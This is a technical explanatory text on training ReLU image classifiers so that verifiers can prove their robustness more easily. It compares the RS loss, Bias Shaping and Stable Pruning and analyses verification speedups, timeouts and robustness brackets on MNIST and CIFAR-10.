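In the higher accuracy range, PGD broke most of the RS networks' predictions. For C1, no verifier could have proved more than 26.4% of images robust, compared with 56.1% for the other network. These runs suggest that RS training needed stronger settings, and lost more clean accuracy, before the network became robust. They are weaker evidence of how well each method stabilizes neurons.

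The strength of the penalty also has a limit. In a separate series of runs on C1 with 50 test images, Liu and colleagues raised β from 0 to 9:

| β | Clean accuracy | Proved | Stable | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.0% | 0% | 4.8% | 44.4 s |
| 1 | 72.2% | 22% | 42.1% | 45.4 s |
| 3 | 70.0% | 34% | 60.9% | 39.9 s |
| 6 | 67.1% | 32% | 71.8% | 23.7 s |
| 9 | 66.0% | 32% | 74.3% | 19.4 s |

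Raising β above 3 made more neurons stable and halved verification time, but the verifier proved no more images robust, and clean accuracy kept falling. A developer who wants the highest provable accuracy would stop at about 3, while one who has to verify many images might accept a larger value for speed.

### Bias Shaping

Penalties change the bounds through many small gradient steps. Xu and colleagues propose two methods that change the parameters directly. Every few batches, both methods pause training, estimate l and u for each neuron with any of the estimators described earlier, and edit the network.

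The method they call Bias Shaping works as follows:

1. Find all neurons with l < 0 < u.
2. Rank them by the distance from zero to the nearer bound.
3. Select those with the smallest distances, up to a fixed percentage of the unstable neurons, and skip any above a threshold that adapts during training.
4. If u is the nearer bound, subtract u from the neuron's bias. If l is nearer, add −l to it.

For a neuron with bounds of −0.5 and 1.5, step 4 adds 0.5 to the bias, which moves the bounds to 0 and 2. The neuron immediately becomes stable-active, but its lower bound is exactly 0, so the next gradient step could make it unstable again. Repeating the procedure throughout training helps correct this.

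Bias Shaping needs only the values of the bounds, not their gradients. This makes slow estimators more practical than with the RS loss, which requires computing bounds and their gradients for every batch. Xu and colleagues applied Bias Shaping every 5, 25 or 50 batches, depending on the network, and changed 2% or 5% of the unstable neurons each time.

However, the same shift applies to every image and, in a convolutional layer, to every position of the filter. The algorithm takes a single pair of bounds per neuron. If these are the lowest and highest values over a batch, the shift makes the neuron linear across the whole batch, which is much stricter than verification requires.

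Bias Shaping ranks almost stable neurons first, so it selects very unstable ones only when few others remain, and the threshold may exclude them altogether. It therefore does not fully solve the RS loss's difficulty with wide intervals, but once it selects a neuron, the size of the shift does not depend on a vanishing gradient.

On a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, the RS loss raised the share of stable neurons by more than 26 percentage points without reducing accuracy. Bias Shaping added another 7 points but lowered accuracy by just over one point.

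### Stable Pruning

Stable Pruning removes neurons instead of shifting them. It adapts DropNet, a method that repeatedly removes a small share of the least important neurons and lets training repair the damage. The steps are:

1. Mark every stable-inactive neuron for removal. These output zero anyway, so removing them changes nothing in the region that the bounds cover.
2. Rank the unstable neurons by u, from smallest to largest.
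3. Mark those with the smallest u, subject to a percentage limit and an adaptive threshold.
4. Set the weights and biases of the marked neurons to zero.

Ranking neurons by their upper bound u limits the immediate damage from setting them to zero. A neuron with bounds of −2 and 0.1 never outputs more than 0.1 in the region, so setting it to zero barely changes what the next layer receives. The remaining neurons can then adapt during further training. Stable-active neurons have to stay because they pass on their inputs, so removing them would change the network.

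The paper's opening example seems to use a different rule. It treats a neuron with bounds of −0.2 and 2.2 as nearly stable, because the lower bound is only 0.2 from zero, and removes it. But this neuron is close to being stable-active, and removing it can take away an output of up to 2.2. The algorithm's ranking by u would place it much later. Anyone implementing the method should follow the ranking, since the aim is to disturb the network as little as possible.

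On a convolutional CIFAR-10 network, where most neurons were already stable, Stable Pruning increased stability the most without a loss of accuracy, but only by about one percentage point. Xu and colleagues suggest that large networks tolerate pruning better because they have more neurons to spare.

They tuned the settings of both new methods but took the weight of the RS loss from earlier work, which should have favoured the new methods. Even so, they found that the RS loss generally performed well when accuracy had to stay the same. Bias Shaping and Stable Pruning sped up verifiers in some tests, particularly where a small drop in accuracy was acceptable.

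### Replacing ReLUs with linear functions

According to Liu and colleagues, linearity grafting, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2022, replaces unstable neurons with linear ones. A linear neuron cannot switch, so it never needs a split, whatever the image or perturbation radius, whereas a ReLU stabilized at one radius may become unstable at a larger one. The resulting architecture is non-standard, and Xu and colleagues object that both the verifier and the software that runs the network need special support for it. They also object that linear neurons add computation without helping the network represent complex data, though this objection is weaker if a developer can merge the linear neurons into the next layer's weights.

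### Comparing the methods

The choice depends partly on what the training software and the verifier can support:

| Method | What it needs | What it changes | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS loss | Bounds and their gradients for every batch | Training loss | Time and memory for bounds; little gradient for wide intervals |
| NRSLoss | The same, plus batch normalization | Training loss | Same as the RS loss; small measured gains |
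| Distance penalty | Bounds and their gradients for every batch | Training loss | Time for bounds; no safety margin |
| Behaviour consistency | A search for a neighbour of each image | Training loss | About as much time as adversarial training; weak control over signs |
| Bias Shaping | Bounds every few batches, without gradients | Biases of selected neurons | Abrupt changes that affect all images |
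| Stable Pruning | Bounds every few batches, without gradients | Removes selected neurons | Lost capacity; cannot remove stable-active neurons |
| Linear replacement | A way to choose neurons | Replaces ReLUs with linear functions | Lost nonlinearity; special support in the verifier |

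## Training a network with the penalty

Adding the RS loss to the training code takes only a few lines. Most of the work is choosing its weight λ, which requires training a control network without the penalty and running a verifier on the network trained with each candidate value of λ.

### The procedure

The outer loop compares networks:

```
fix the property, the radius ε and the largest acceptable accuracy loss D
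S ← a few hundred images kept out of training

control ← TRAIN(λ = 0)
verify control on S; record unstable neurons, proofs,
    counterexamples and timeouts
if timeouts are rare and runs are fast enough: return control

best ← control
for λ in increasing order:
    net ← TRAIN(λ)
    if accuracy(control) − accuracy(net) > D: end the search
    verify net on S
    if net has at least as many proofs as best: best ← net
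return best
```

This keeps the largest weight whose accuracy loss is acceptable, unless a smaller weight led to more proofs. The training function follows the procedure of Xiao and colleagues:

```
TRAIN(λ):
    for epoch t = 1, …, T:
        r ← 0.01 + (ε − 0.01) · min(1, 2t/T)
        for each batch of images x with labels y:
            x* ← adversarial images within r of x
            loss ← average of L(x*, y) + μ · Σ|w|
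            if λ > 0 and t > start:
                l, u ← neuron bounds around x at radius ε
                loss ← loss + λ · average of Σ −tanh(1 + ul)
            update the weights to lower the loss
    set weights smaller than 0.001 in size to zero
    replace ReLUs that are on for under 10% of training images with zero
    replace ReLUs that are off for under 10% with the identity
```

On MNIST, Xiao and colleagues trained for 70 epochs (passes through the training images) with a batch size of 32, and applied the penalty from the start. On CIFAR-10, they trained for 250 epochs and applied the penalty only in the last 50. The learning rate was 0.0001 for both.

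The attack radius r grows over the first half of training and then stays at ε, which helped training converge. The starting value of 0.01 suits MNIST, but CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 (about 0.008) needs a smaller one if pixels are scaled from 0 to 1. The paper describes this schedule only for the attack, so anyone reimplementing it has to decide whether to use r or ε for the neuron bounds in the first half. The pseudocode uses ε. The choice probably matters little, because Xiao and colleagues found that adding the penalty only in the last 20% of training, when r has already reached ε, made no significant difference on MNIST.

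Xiao and colleagues' released code divides the work the same way. One script trains the network from a configuration file, another post-processes it and converts it for the verifier, and a third runs the MILP verifier on a chosen range of test images. Other scripts extract provable accuracy, solve times and, optionally, the number of stable ReLUs from the results. That number is worth extracting because several of the failures described below are hard to tell apart without it.

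### What the control network should include

The control network should be trained in the same way, but without the RS loss. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, Xiao and colleagues counted about 1,518 unstable neurons per image after adversarial training alone. Adding the L1 penalty and pruning reduced this to 278, and adding the RS loss reduced it further to 101. The RS loss therefore accounts for a reduction of 177 neurons per image, but using adversarial training alone as the control would put its effect at about 1,417.

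The researchers first set the L1 weight μ to the highest value that did not reduce test accuracy. Choosing such settings on images held out from the training set is safer, because choosing them on the test set makes the final test accuracy look slightly too good.

Results from Xu and colleagues give a reason to check for timeouts before adding any penalty. They could solve 1,156 of the 1,288 problems in the 2022 verification competition within 30 seconds, nearly all with a coarse approximation or an attack. Robustness is usually easy to prove at very small radii and easy to refute at very large ones, so verifiers may never have to split on neurons. To get harder problems, they chose radii at which proofs and counterexamples were about equally common. This is a good way to test a stability method, but a developer with a real requirement has to use the radius it specifies, and may find that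 the control is already fast enough to verify.

### When to apply the penalty

Adding the penalty late saves time because most epochs then need no neuron bounds. It also shortens the search over λ. If the penalty starts after 80% of training, that first part is the same for every λ, so a developer can save the network and the optimizer's state at that point and train the remaining 20% once for each λ. Trying six values, including zero, would then take as long as two full training runs instead of six.

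Xu and colleagues apply the RS loss to every batch, with λ = 0.0001, but apply Bias Shaping and Stable Pruning only at intervals ("interval scheduling"). Stable Pruning, for example, edited their smallest network every 5 batches and the other two every 50, which gave the networks time to recover through ordinary training between edits. The RS loss needs such pauses less because each gradient step already balances it against the classification loss.

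An edit close to the end of training leaves the network little time to recover. Xu and colleagues trained for 20 epochs and kept the network with the highest test accuracy from the last five epochs. This guards against a badly timed edit, but the choice is based only on accuracy, so the chosen network may not be the most stable of the five. Their open-source framework, OCTOPUS, can combine any of the three methods with any of their six bound estimators, and can apply several methods in one run, together or in sequence.

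### Searching for the weight

Xiao and colleagues searched for a suitable λ separately for each dataset and radius:

| Dataset and radius | L1 weight μ | RS weight λ | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.00002 | 0.00012 | −0.26 points |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 0.00002 | 0.00010 | −0.30 points |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.00002 | 0.00012 | −0.42 points |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.00001 | 0.001 | −3.52 points |
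| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.00001 | 0.002 | −10.24 points |

The penalty weights for MNIST were chosen to keep clean accuracy within 0.5 percentage points of the control. On CIFAR-10, the weights were roughly 10 to 20 times as high, and clean accuracy was allowed to fall much more. The CIFAR-10 weights may be higher partly because the penalty was applied for only 50 epochs.

Making a very unstable neuron safely stable lowers the training loss by about 2λ. For comparison, a network that gives ten classes equal probability has a cross-entropy loss of about 2.3. With the CIFAR-10 weight of λ = 0.002, stabilizing about 575 neurons lowers the training loss by that much. With the MNIST weight of λ = 0.00012, it would take about 9,600 neurons, twice as many as the MNIST network has. The CIFAR-10 penalty can therefore be comparable in size to the classification loss, while the MNIST penalty is small beside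 it.

A sensible way to tune λ is to start near the published value for the most similar problem and increase it by a factor of two or three at a time. Because the RS loss is a sum over neurons, a network with ten times as many ReLUs may need a smaller λ to keep the same balance between the RS loss and the rest of the training loss.

The number of images verified limits how finely the search can distinguish between penalty weights. If the verifier proves robustness for about 90% of 200 images, the standard error is about two percentage points, nearly as large as the gain from the RS loss on MNIST at ε = 0.1. Using the same images for every network removes much of this noise from the comparison.

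### Why adversarial training stays

A stable network need not be robust. Suppose every neuron is stable around an image, so that the margin between the correct class and a rival is a linear function of the pixels. If the margin is 2 at the original image and the function has 784 weights of average size 0.05, the worst perturbation at ε = 0.1 lowers the margin by

0.1 × 784 × 0.05 = 3.92

The verifier immediately finds an adversarial example for the image. The RS loss alone would give no reason to change this network, since it has no unstable neurons. Adversarial training would change it, because the adversarial image increases the classification loss.

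The same sum shows why adversarial training also helps the verifier a little. In a linear network, an attack can lower a score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so training against attacks acts like an L1 penalty. Xiao and colleagues saw many sparse layers in nonlinear networks too. Liu and colleagues write that adversarial training does not contribute to verifiability, but the two views differ little in practice, because Xiao and colleagues agree that it is not enough by itself. With adversarial training alone, their verifier proved robustness for only 19 of 100 MNIST images, even with an hour for each.

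Some measures of success do not distinguish stability from robustness. Xu and colleagues count a problem as solved whether the verifier proves the property or finds a counterexample. This tests the verifier's speed fairly, but a network could score well because counterexamples are easy to find. They describe no adversarial training, and their MNIST radii run from 0.012 to 0.020, far below the 0.1 to 0.3 used by Xiao and colleagues. A developer who wants a robust network should count proofs separately from counterexamples.

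### Reading the verifier's results

Every test image ends up in one of three groups: proved robust, shown not to be robust (which includes images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation), or timed out. Xiao and colleagues publish enough figures to work out all three, for a limit of 120 seconds:

| Setting and network | Proved | Not robust | Timed out | Unstable neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
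| MNIST 0.1, control | 91.58% | 5.55% | 2.87% | 278 |
| MNIST 0.1, RS loss | 94.33% | 5.62% | 0.05% | 101 |
| MNIST 0.3, control | 77.99% | 16.17% | 5.84% | 161 |
| MNIST 0.3, RS loss | 80.68% | 18.30% | 1.02% | 102 |
| MNIST 0.3, RS loss, large network | 59.60% | 16.30% | 24.10% | 251 |
| CIFAR-10 8/255, control | 7.09% | 66.54% | 26.37% | 666 |
| CIFAR-10 8/255, RS loss | 20.27% | 77.26% | 2.47% | 54 |

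**Too little weight** on the RS loss leaves many unstable neurons and many timeouts, while clean accuracy stays close to the control's. The CIFAR-10 control, which has no RS loss, is the extreme case. The obvious response is to raise the weight, λ.

Raising the penalty weight after timeouts have almost disappeared lowers clean accuracy. In the MNIST network with λ = 0.00012, only five of 10,000 images timed out, so a larger weight could add at most five proofs unless it also made the network more robust. Xiao and colleagues also tried λ = 0.0005, which produced a network with 16% as many unstable neurons as the control. It was much faster to verify, but its clean accuracy was a full percentage point lower. They warn that too high a weight can also reduce provable accuracy.

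Fewer timeouts can therefore mean more counterexamples as well as more proofs. On CIFAR-10, the RS loss reduced timeouts by 23.9 percentage points. The share of images proved robust rose by 13.2 points, and the share shown not to be robust rose by the other 10.7. Some of these non-robust images were probably non-robust in the control too, but the verifier ran out of time before finding a counterexample. Others may have become vulnerable through training, which would fit the fall in accuracy under a PGD attack from 31.28% to 26.78%. The published totals don't distinguish these cases, but a developer can do so by running the verifier for longer on the control for each image with a new counterexample.

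A network that is too large can test well but be hard to verify. At ε = 0.3, the large MNIST network had higher clean accuracy than the small one (97.54% against 97.33%) and higher accuracy under attack (93.25% against 92.05%), but the verifier proved only 59.60% of its images robust and timed out on nearly a quarter. The percentage of stable ReLUs is misleading here, because it was also higher in the large network (about 99.5% of 48,064 ReLUs, compared with 98% in the small network). The number of unstable ReLUs is a better guide, but still incomplete. The small control network at ε = 0.1 had more of them (278) than the large network, yet far fewer timeouts. Each step of the search also involves many more variables in the large network.

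The same large architecture did not have this problem at ε = 0.1, where it had about 120 unstable neurons and no timeouts on the 1,000 images tested. Avoiding the problem at ε = 0.3 might have required a higher λ, tighter bounds during training than naive intervals gave, or fewer neurons.

Accuracy under attack is a poor substitute for these counts at larger radii. At ε = 0.3, the small RS network correctly classified 92.05% of images under PGD attack, but the verifier's counterexamples show that at most 81.70% are robust. PGD therefore missed adversarial examples for at least a tenth of the test set. At ε = 0.1, the gap is less than one percentage point.

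### Verifying at a different radius

A network trained at one radius may have many unstable neurons at a larger one. For a neuron in the first layer, the radius at which it becomes unstable has a simple formula, ignoring the limits on pixel values:

|z(x)| / Σ|w|

At the image (0.7, 0.3), the neuron z = x₁ − x₂ stays stable as long as each pixel changes by at most 0.4/2 = 0.2. Training with the penalty at ε = 0.1 does little to raise that limit.

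The problem arises only when the verification radius is larger than the training radius. The region for a smaller radius lies inside the region for a larger one, so any neuron that is stable at 0.3 is also stable at 0.1 around the same image. A developer who needs proofs at several radii should therefore train at the largest, although this lowers clean accuracy. The networks that Xiao and colleagues trained with the RS loss had a clean accuracy of 98.68% at ε = 0.1 and 97.33% at ε = 0.3. The instructions for their code recommend verifying at the radius used in training.

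Counting unstable neurons on the same images at both the training and verification radii can reveal a mismatch. If the count is low at the training radius and several times higher at the verification radius, the penalty worked but over too small a region. If the count is high at both, λ is probably too small or the penalty's gradients are vanishing.

### Neurons that never switch on

A neuron that is off for every image counts as stable, but it contributes nothing to the network's output. The classification loss sends no gradient back through it, so it is unlikely to recover.

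Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) found in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* that certified training with interval arithmetic is strongly biased towards inactive neurons. Because an inactive neuron adds no width to later intervals, training can tighten its bounds by switching neurons off. The bias was worse when training raised the radius to its full value faster.

For a single neuron, the RS loss does not favor being inactive over being active, since bounds of −2 and −0.5 give the same penalty as bounds of 0.5 and 2. But switching one neuron off can lower the penalties of later ones, so a bias toward inactive neurons could still arise indirectly. This bias is easy to confuse with the effect of setting λ too high, because both reduce unstable neurons, timeouts and clean accuracy. Counting how many training images activate each ReLU, which the ReLU pruning step already does,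 can reveal the bias. A growing number of zero counts points to dead neurons.

Shi and colleagues add a regularizer that balances the active and inactive neurons in each layer. Let c be the midpoint of a neuron's bounds and c̄ the mean midpoint in the layer. The regularizer uses two ratios, in which the sums run over stable neurons only:

α = Σ_active c / Σ_inactive |c|

β = Σ_active (c − c̄)² / Σ_inactive (c − c̄)²

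The layer's penalty is

[max(0, τ − min(α, 1/α)) + max(0, τ − min(β, 1/β))] / τ

and training averages it over the layers. The tolerance τ is at most 1, and the penalty is zero when both ratios lie between τ and 1/τ.

For example, if a layer has one active neuron with a midpoint of 1 and two inactive neurons with midpoints of −2, then α = 1/4 and β = 2. With τ = 0.5, the first term is 0.25 and the second is zero, so the penalty is 0.5. Raising the active neuron's midpoint to 2 makes α = 1/2 and removes the penalty. The second ratio guards against a layer in which one very active neuron offsets many dead ones. If all the active neurons share one midpoint, all the inactive ones share another and none are unstable, β equals the number of inactive neurons divided by the number of active ones.

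Shi and colleagues use the balancing regularizer only while the radius is growing. Its weight falls linearly from a starting value to zero as the radius grows to its target. They combine it with a second regularizer that keeps interval widths from growing between layers. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, with 160 epochs and five runs per setting, adding the balancing regularizer to the interval-width regularizer reduced clean error from 53.08% to 51.72%, and the share of images not proved robust from 66.74% to 65.58%. With 70 epochs, both changes were smaller than the variation between runs.

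Shi and colleagues note that the regularizer has a different aim from the RS loss. It is not designed to make unstable neurons stable, and it can even work against stability, since one way to raise α is to move inactive neurons' midpoints towards zero. It also has no effect in any layer that lacks either active or inactive neurons, so it cannot revive a layer that is entirely dead. Shi and colleagues tested it in certified training, not with the RS loss. A developer who finds many dead neurons in an RS network should therefore try a smaller λ or L1 weight, or a later start for the penalty, before adding a third term that needs its own tuning.

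## Measured speedups and what they cost in accuracy

Most of the measurements come from two studies. Xiao and colleagues (ICLR 2019) tested the RS loss with one verifier, the MILP program of Tjeng and colleagues. Xu and colleagues (TACAS 2024) tested 18 ways of stabilizing neurons with three verifiers that had done well in the 2022 competition. Verifiers have improved since then, so neither study measures how the same training would affect a current one.

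### Five comparisons with a MILP verifier

For each dataset and radius, Xiao and colleagues trained two small convolutional networks that differed only in the RS loss. Both had adversarial training, the L1 penalty and the two pruning steps. The verifier ran on all 10,000 test images, using version 7.5.2 of the Gurobi solver on eight processor cores, with a limit of 120 seconds for solving each image. Each cell gives the control first and the RS network second:

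| Setting | Clean accuracy | Provable accuracy | Unstable neurons | Mean solve time | Mean build time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.94% / 98.68% | 91.58% / 94.33% | 278 / 101 | 6.43 s / 0.49 s | 9.61 s / 4.98 s |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 98.40% / 98.10% | 86.45% / 89.79% | 198 / 108 | 9.41 s / 1.13 s | 7.15 s / 4.43 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.75% / 97.33% | 77.99% / 80.68% | 161 / 102 | 11.80 s / 2.78 s | 5.14 s / 4.34 s |
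| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.64% / 61.12% | 45.53% / 45.93% | 360 / 234 | 21.75 s / 13.50 s | 66.42 s / 52.58 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.69% / 40.45% | 7.09% / 20.27% | 666 / 54 | 82.91 s / 22.33 s | 73.28 s / 38.84 s |

On MNIST, the ReLU stability (RS) loss made solving 4 to 13 times faster. Networks trained with the RS loss misclassified 26 to 42 more of the 10,000 clean images than networks trained without it, and the verifier proved robustness for 269 to 334 more images.

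The trade-off was much worse on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Solving was 1.6 times faster and the verifier proved 40 more images robust, but the network misclassified 352 more clean images. The gain of 40 proofs is small enough that another training run might have reversed it. Xiao and colleagues published one network of each kind per setting, so their results don't show how much runs vary. The changes at 8/255 are too large for this to be a concern. Solving was 3.7 times faster and the verifier proved 1,318 more images robust, but the network misclassified 1,024 more clean images.

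The speedup is only loosely related to the number of unstable neurons. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the RS loss removed 92% of them, more than in any other setting, but made solving only 3.7 times faster. On MNIST at 0.1, it removed 64% and made solving 13 times faster. The CIFAR-10 RS network has about half as many unstable neurons as the MNIST one, yet the solver takes 45 times as long per image. One likely reason is that the CIFAR-10 problem is larger. Each image has 3,072 input values, compared with 784 for MNIST, and the L1 penalty was half as strong, so more weights probably stayed away from zero.

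### The contribution of each training step

The control networks were already far easier to verify than ordinary adversarially trained ones. For MNIST at ε = 0.1, Xiao and colleagues added their methods one at a time and verified the network after each addition:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Provable accuracy | Unstable neurons | Mean solve time | Mean build time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 99.17% | 19.00% | 1,518 | 2,970.43 s | 650.93 s |
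| With L1 penalty | 99.00% | 82.17% | 505 | 21.99 s | 79.13 s |
| With small weights set to zero | 98.99% | 89.13% | 503 | 11.71 s | 19.30 s |
| With ReLU pruning (the control) | 98.94% | 91.58% | 278 | 6.43 s | 9.61 s |
| With RS loss | 98.68% | 94.33% | 101 | 0.49 s | 4.98 s |

The first row is not comparable with the others. Verification was so slow that Xiao and colleagues ran it on only the first 100 images, and they allowed an hour for each instead of 120 seconds. The 135-fold difference between the first two solve times therefore partly reflects the different time limits. Even with an hour, 77 of the 100 searches ran out of time, so a 120-second limit would have put the mean between 92 and 120 seconds. With that limit in both rows, the L1 penalty would have made solving about 4 to 5.5 times faster. This figure understates the full speedup because it ignores how long the unfinished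 searches would have continued.

The limit and the images are the same from the second row onwards. Setting small weights to zero made solving 1.9 times faster, ReLU pruning another 1.8 times, and the RS loss another 13 times.

The methods rank differently on build time. Setting small weights to zero cut it to about a quarter, while ReLU pruning and the RS loss each roughly halved it. In total build and solve time, setting small weights to zero made verification 3.3 times faster, and the RS loss made it 2.9 times faster. Setting small weights to zero led to one fewer correct classification in 10,000, and the RS loss led to 26 fewer. A developer should therefore set small weights to zero first, then measure what the RS loss adds.

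Each step's contribution also depends on the order in which the steps are added. Xiao and colleagues do not report results for the RS loss without the L1 penalty or pruning, so it is unclear how much the loss would help by itself. It may help less than the table suggests, because Liu and colleagues used the RS loss for their MNIST baseline, mentioning neither an L1 penalty nor pruning, and nearly all the neurons stayed unstable.

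The more heavily penalized network for the same setting (λ = 0.0005) had 16% as many unstable neurons as the control and 1.00 point less clean accuracy. It was 65 times faster to solve than the control, compared with 13 times for the network trained with the smaller weight. The mean solve times of the two penalized networks were about 0.1 and 0.49 seconds, so the larger penalty saved about 0.4 seconds per image and lost another 74 correct classifications in 10,000. Building the problem takes about 5 seconds, though Xiao and colleagues do not give a build time for this network. Unless it was much shorter, the heavier penalty was not worth the lost accuracy.

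### Speedups with build time included

Xiao and colleagues concentrate on solve time because they consider it more directly related to verification. But the verifier cannot solve a problem before building it, so anyone waiting for an answer waits for both. Adding the two means gives:

| Setting | Control, total | RS network, total | Speedup in solving | Speedup in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 16.04 s | 5.47 s | 13.1 | 2.9 |
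| MNIST, 0.2 | 16.56 s | 5.56 s | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 16.94 s | 7.12 s | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.17 s | 66.08 s | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 156.19 s | 61.17 s | 3.7 | 2.6 |

The speedups on MNIST shrink from 4–13× to 2.4–3.0×. This is still a useful saving, since at ε = 0.1 verifying all 10,000 images one after another would take about 15 hours instead of 45.

Total time falls by a smaller factor than solve time because the RS loss shortens solving far more than building. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, building accounts for 91% of the remaining time. Even if solving took no time, the total speedup over the control would rise only from 2.9 to 3.2. In the larger, six-layer network for the same setting, the mean solve time was 0.27 seconds and the mean build time was 157 seconds. Xiao and colleagues verified their large networks on only 1,000 images because of the long build times.

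The RS loss also shortened build time in all five settings, because fewer neurons needed tighter bounds. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it saved more build time (13.8 seconds per image) than solve time (8.3 seconds).

Solve time is still worth looking at separately, because build time depends heavily on how the verifier computes its bounds, which the user can change. A verifier that computes tight bounds quickly on a GPU spends much less time on the build, so its total speedup could be closer to the solve-time speedup. For the verifier that Xiao and colleagues ran, however, the total speedup is the better measure of what a user would gain.

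### How timeouts change the average

Xiao and colleagues counted each search that reached the time limit as 120 seconds. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the control network timed out on 287 images, which account for more than half of its mean solve time (3.44 of 6.43 seconds). The RS network's five timeouts add only 0.06 seconds to its mean.

The speedup therefore depends on how one counts an unfinished search. These are the mean solve times under four conventions:

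| Value given to a timeout | Control | RS network | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the average | 3.07 s | 0.43 s | 7 |
| 120 seconds, as published | 6.43 s | 0.49 s | 13 |
| 240 seconds | 9.87 s | 0.55 s | 18 |
| One hour | 106 s | 2.2 s | 48 |

All four rows describe the same runs on the same two networks. Excluding timeouts compares the networks on different sets of images, because the control's mean then omits the 287 that were hardest for it. Counting each timeout as 120 seconds gives a lower limit on both means. The control has far more timeouts, so its mean is probably further below the true value, and the published speedup probably understates the speedup for deciding every image. The PAR2 convention counts a timeout as twice the limit, which favors verifiers that finish. The one-hour row is only an illustration, since nobody knows how long those searches would have taken.

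The 120-second time limit also caps the measurable speedup. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the RS network was 3.7 times faster to verify than the control, but more than a quarter of the control's searches timed out. The control's mean solve time could not exceed 120 seconds however hard that network was to verify, so the speedup could not exceed 5.4 (120 divided by the RS network's 22.33 seconds).

The mean does not distinguish a two-minute search from a two-week search, so it is best read alongside the number of proofs. Dividing the number of proofs by the total time combines the two measures. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the verifier produced about 1.6 proofs per hour on the control and 12 on the RS network, a sevenfold improvement. At 2/255, the rate rose from 19 to 25 per hour. But this rate also rises when a network becomes more robust without becoming easier to verify.

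### Whether the networks became more robust

Provable accuracy rose in all five settings, but that does not mean that robustness did. Provable accuracy is only the lower end of a bracket on true robust accuracy. The upper end is either the accuracy under PGD or the share of images for which the verifier found no counterexample, whichever is lower. From the figures of Xiao and colleagues, the brackets are:

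| Setting | Control | RS network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.58% to 94.45% | 94.33% to 94.38% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 86.45% to 90.71% | 89.79% to 89.98% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.99% to 83.83% | 80.68% to 81.70% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 45.53% to 50.23% | 45.93% to 47.79% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 7.09% to 31.28% | 20.27% to 22.74% |

In every row, the RS network's bracket lies entirely inside the control's, so the published results don't determine which network is more robust in any of the five settings. They show that the RS loss makes robustness much easier to measure. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the bracket is 0.05 points wide for the RS network, compared with 2.87 for the control.

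On MNIST at 0.1, the control can match the RS network only if at least 96% of its 287 undecided images are robust. At 0.3, the required share is less than half. Accuracy under PGD suggests little change in either direction. It is almost identical for the two networks at 0.1 and 0.2, and 0.4 points higher for the RS network at 0.3.

The brackets matter most for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The RS network has nearly three times the control's provable accuracy, but the control could be anywhere from 15.7 points less robust to 11 points more robust than the RS network.

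A rough estimate suggests that the control was more robust than the RS network. PGD accuracy on the RS network was 26.78%, which is 4.0 to 6.5 points above its true robust accuracy. If PGD overstated the control's robustness by the same amount, the control's true figure would be between 24.8% and 27.2%, above the whole range for the RS network. PGD would have to overstate the control's robustness by at least 8.5 points for its true figure to fall within the RS network's range. This is possible, since the error varies between networks, and on MNIST at 0.3, PGD overstated the RS network's robustness by more than 10 points. Still, it is more likely that the RS loss produced a network that is somewhat less robust and much easier to prove robust. Clean accuracy also fell by more than 10 points.

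A developer who has to show evidence of robustness for particular inputs gets far more of it from the RS network. For defence alone, the control may be the better network, because having a proof doesn't change whether an attack succeeds.

More computing time could have reduced the uncertainty about the control's robust accuracy. Running the verifier for up to an hour on each of the control's 2,637 timeouts would take up to 2,637 hours, but a random sample of 200 would take at most 200 hours. If the verifier decided all 200, they would give an estimate of the control's robust accuracy with a standard error of about one percentage point. PGD also reduced the uncertainty by finding adversarial examples for at least 218 images on which the verifier timed out, so the upper end of the control's bracket comes from PGD rather than the verifier.

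### Eighteen stabilizers with three verifiers

The five comparisons do not show whether other verifiers benefit. Xu and colleagues tested this with α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB and nnenum, the three best verifiers from the 2022 competition that they could obtain. α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB both combine approximate bounds with branch and bound, whereas nnenum tracks the set of values that the inputs can produce through each layer and splits the set when a neuron is unstable.

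The 18 stabilizers combine each of three methods (the RS loss, Bias Shaping and Stable Pruning) with each of the six ways of estimating bounds. The experiments used three networks: M2 and M6, which classify MNIST digits and have two and six hidden layers of 256 neurons each, and C3, a convolutional network for CIFAR-10. Each result is the average of five training runs with different random seeds.

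Each trained network was tested on 50 verification problems, made from ten images at five radii each, with the radii chosen to make the problems hard. Each problem ran on one processor core with 8 GB of memory and a 300-second time limit.

The largest gains without loss of test accuracy were as follows:

- With the RS loss, a verifier solved up to 5.92 times as many problems as on the baseline network.
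- MN-BaB ran 14 times faster on M2, with the RS loss and naive intervals.
- On M6, nnenum ran up to 5 times faster.
- On C3, α,β-CROWN ran somewhat faster, but the gain was modest.

Giving up about one percentage point of accuracy allowed larger gains. MN-BaB ran more than 30 times faster, and α,β-CROWN solved 1.67 times as many problems on M2 with Bias Shaping.

These results are the best support so far for Xiao and colleagues' claim that their method should speed up any exact verifier. The three verifiers work in different ways, nobody designed the RS loss for any of them, and all three got faster on at least one network. The sizes of the gains need more careful interpretation.

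Because there were only 50 problems in total, a factor of 5.92 means the baseline solved at most about eight on average. MN-BaB solved all 50 on the baseline versions of both M2 and M6, so a developer whose verifier struggled on those networks could have switched to MN-BaB instead of training a new network. The chosen radii were therefore hard for some verifiers but not for all.

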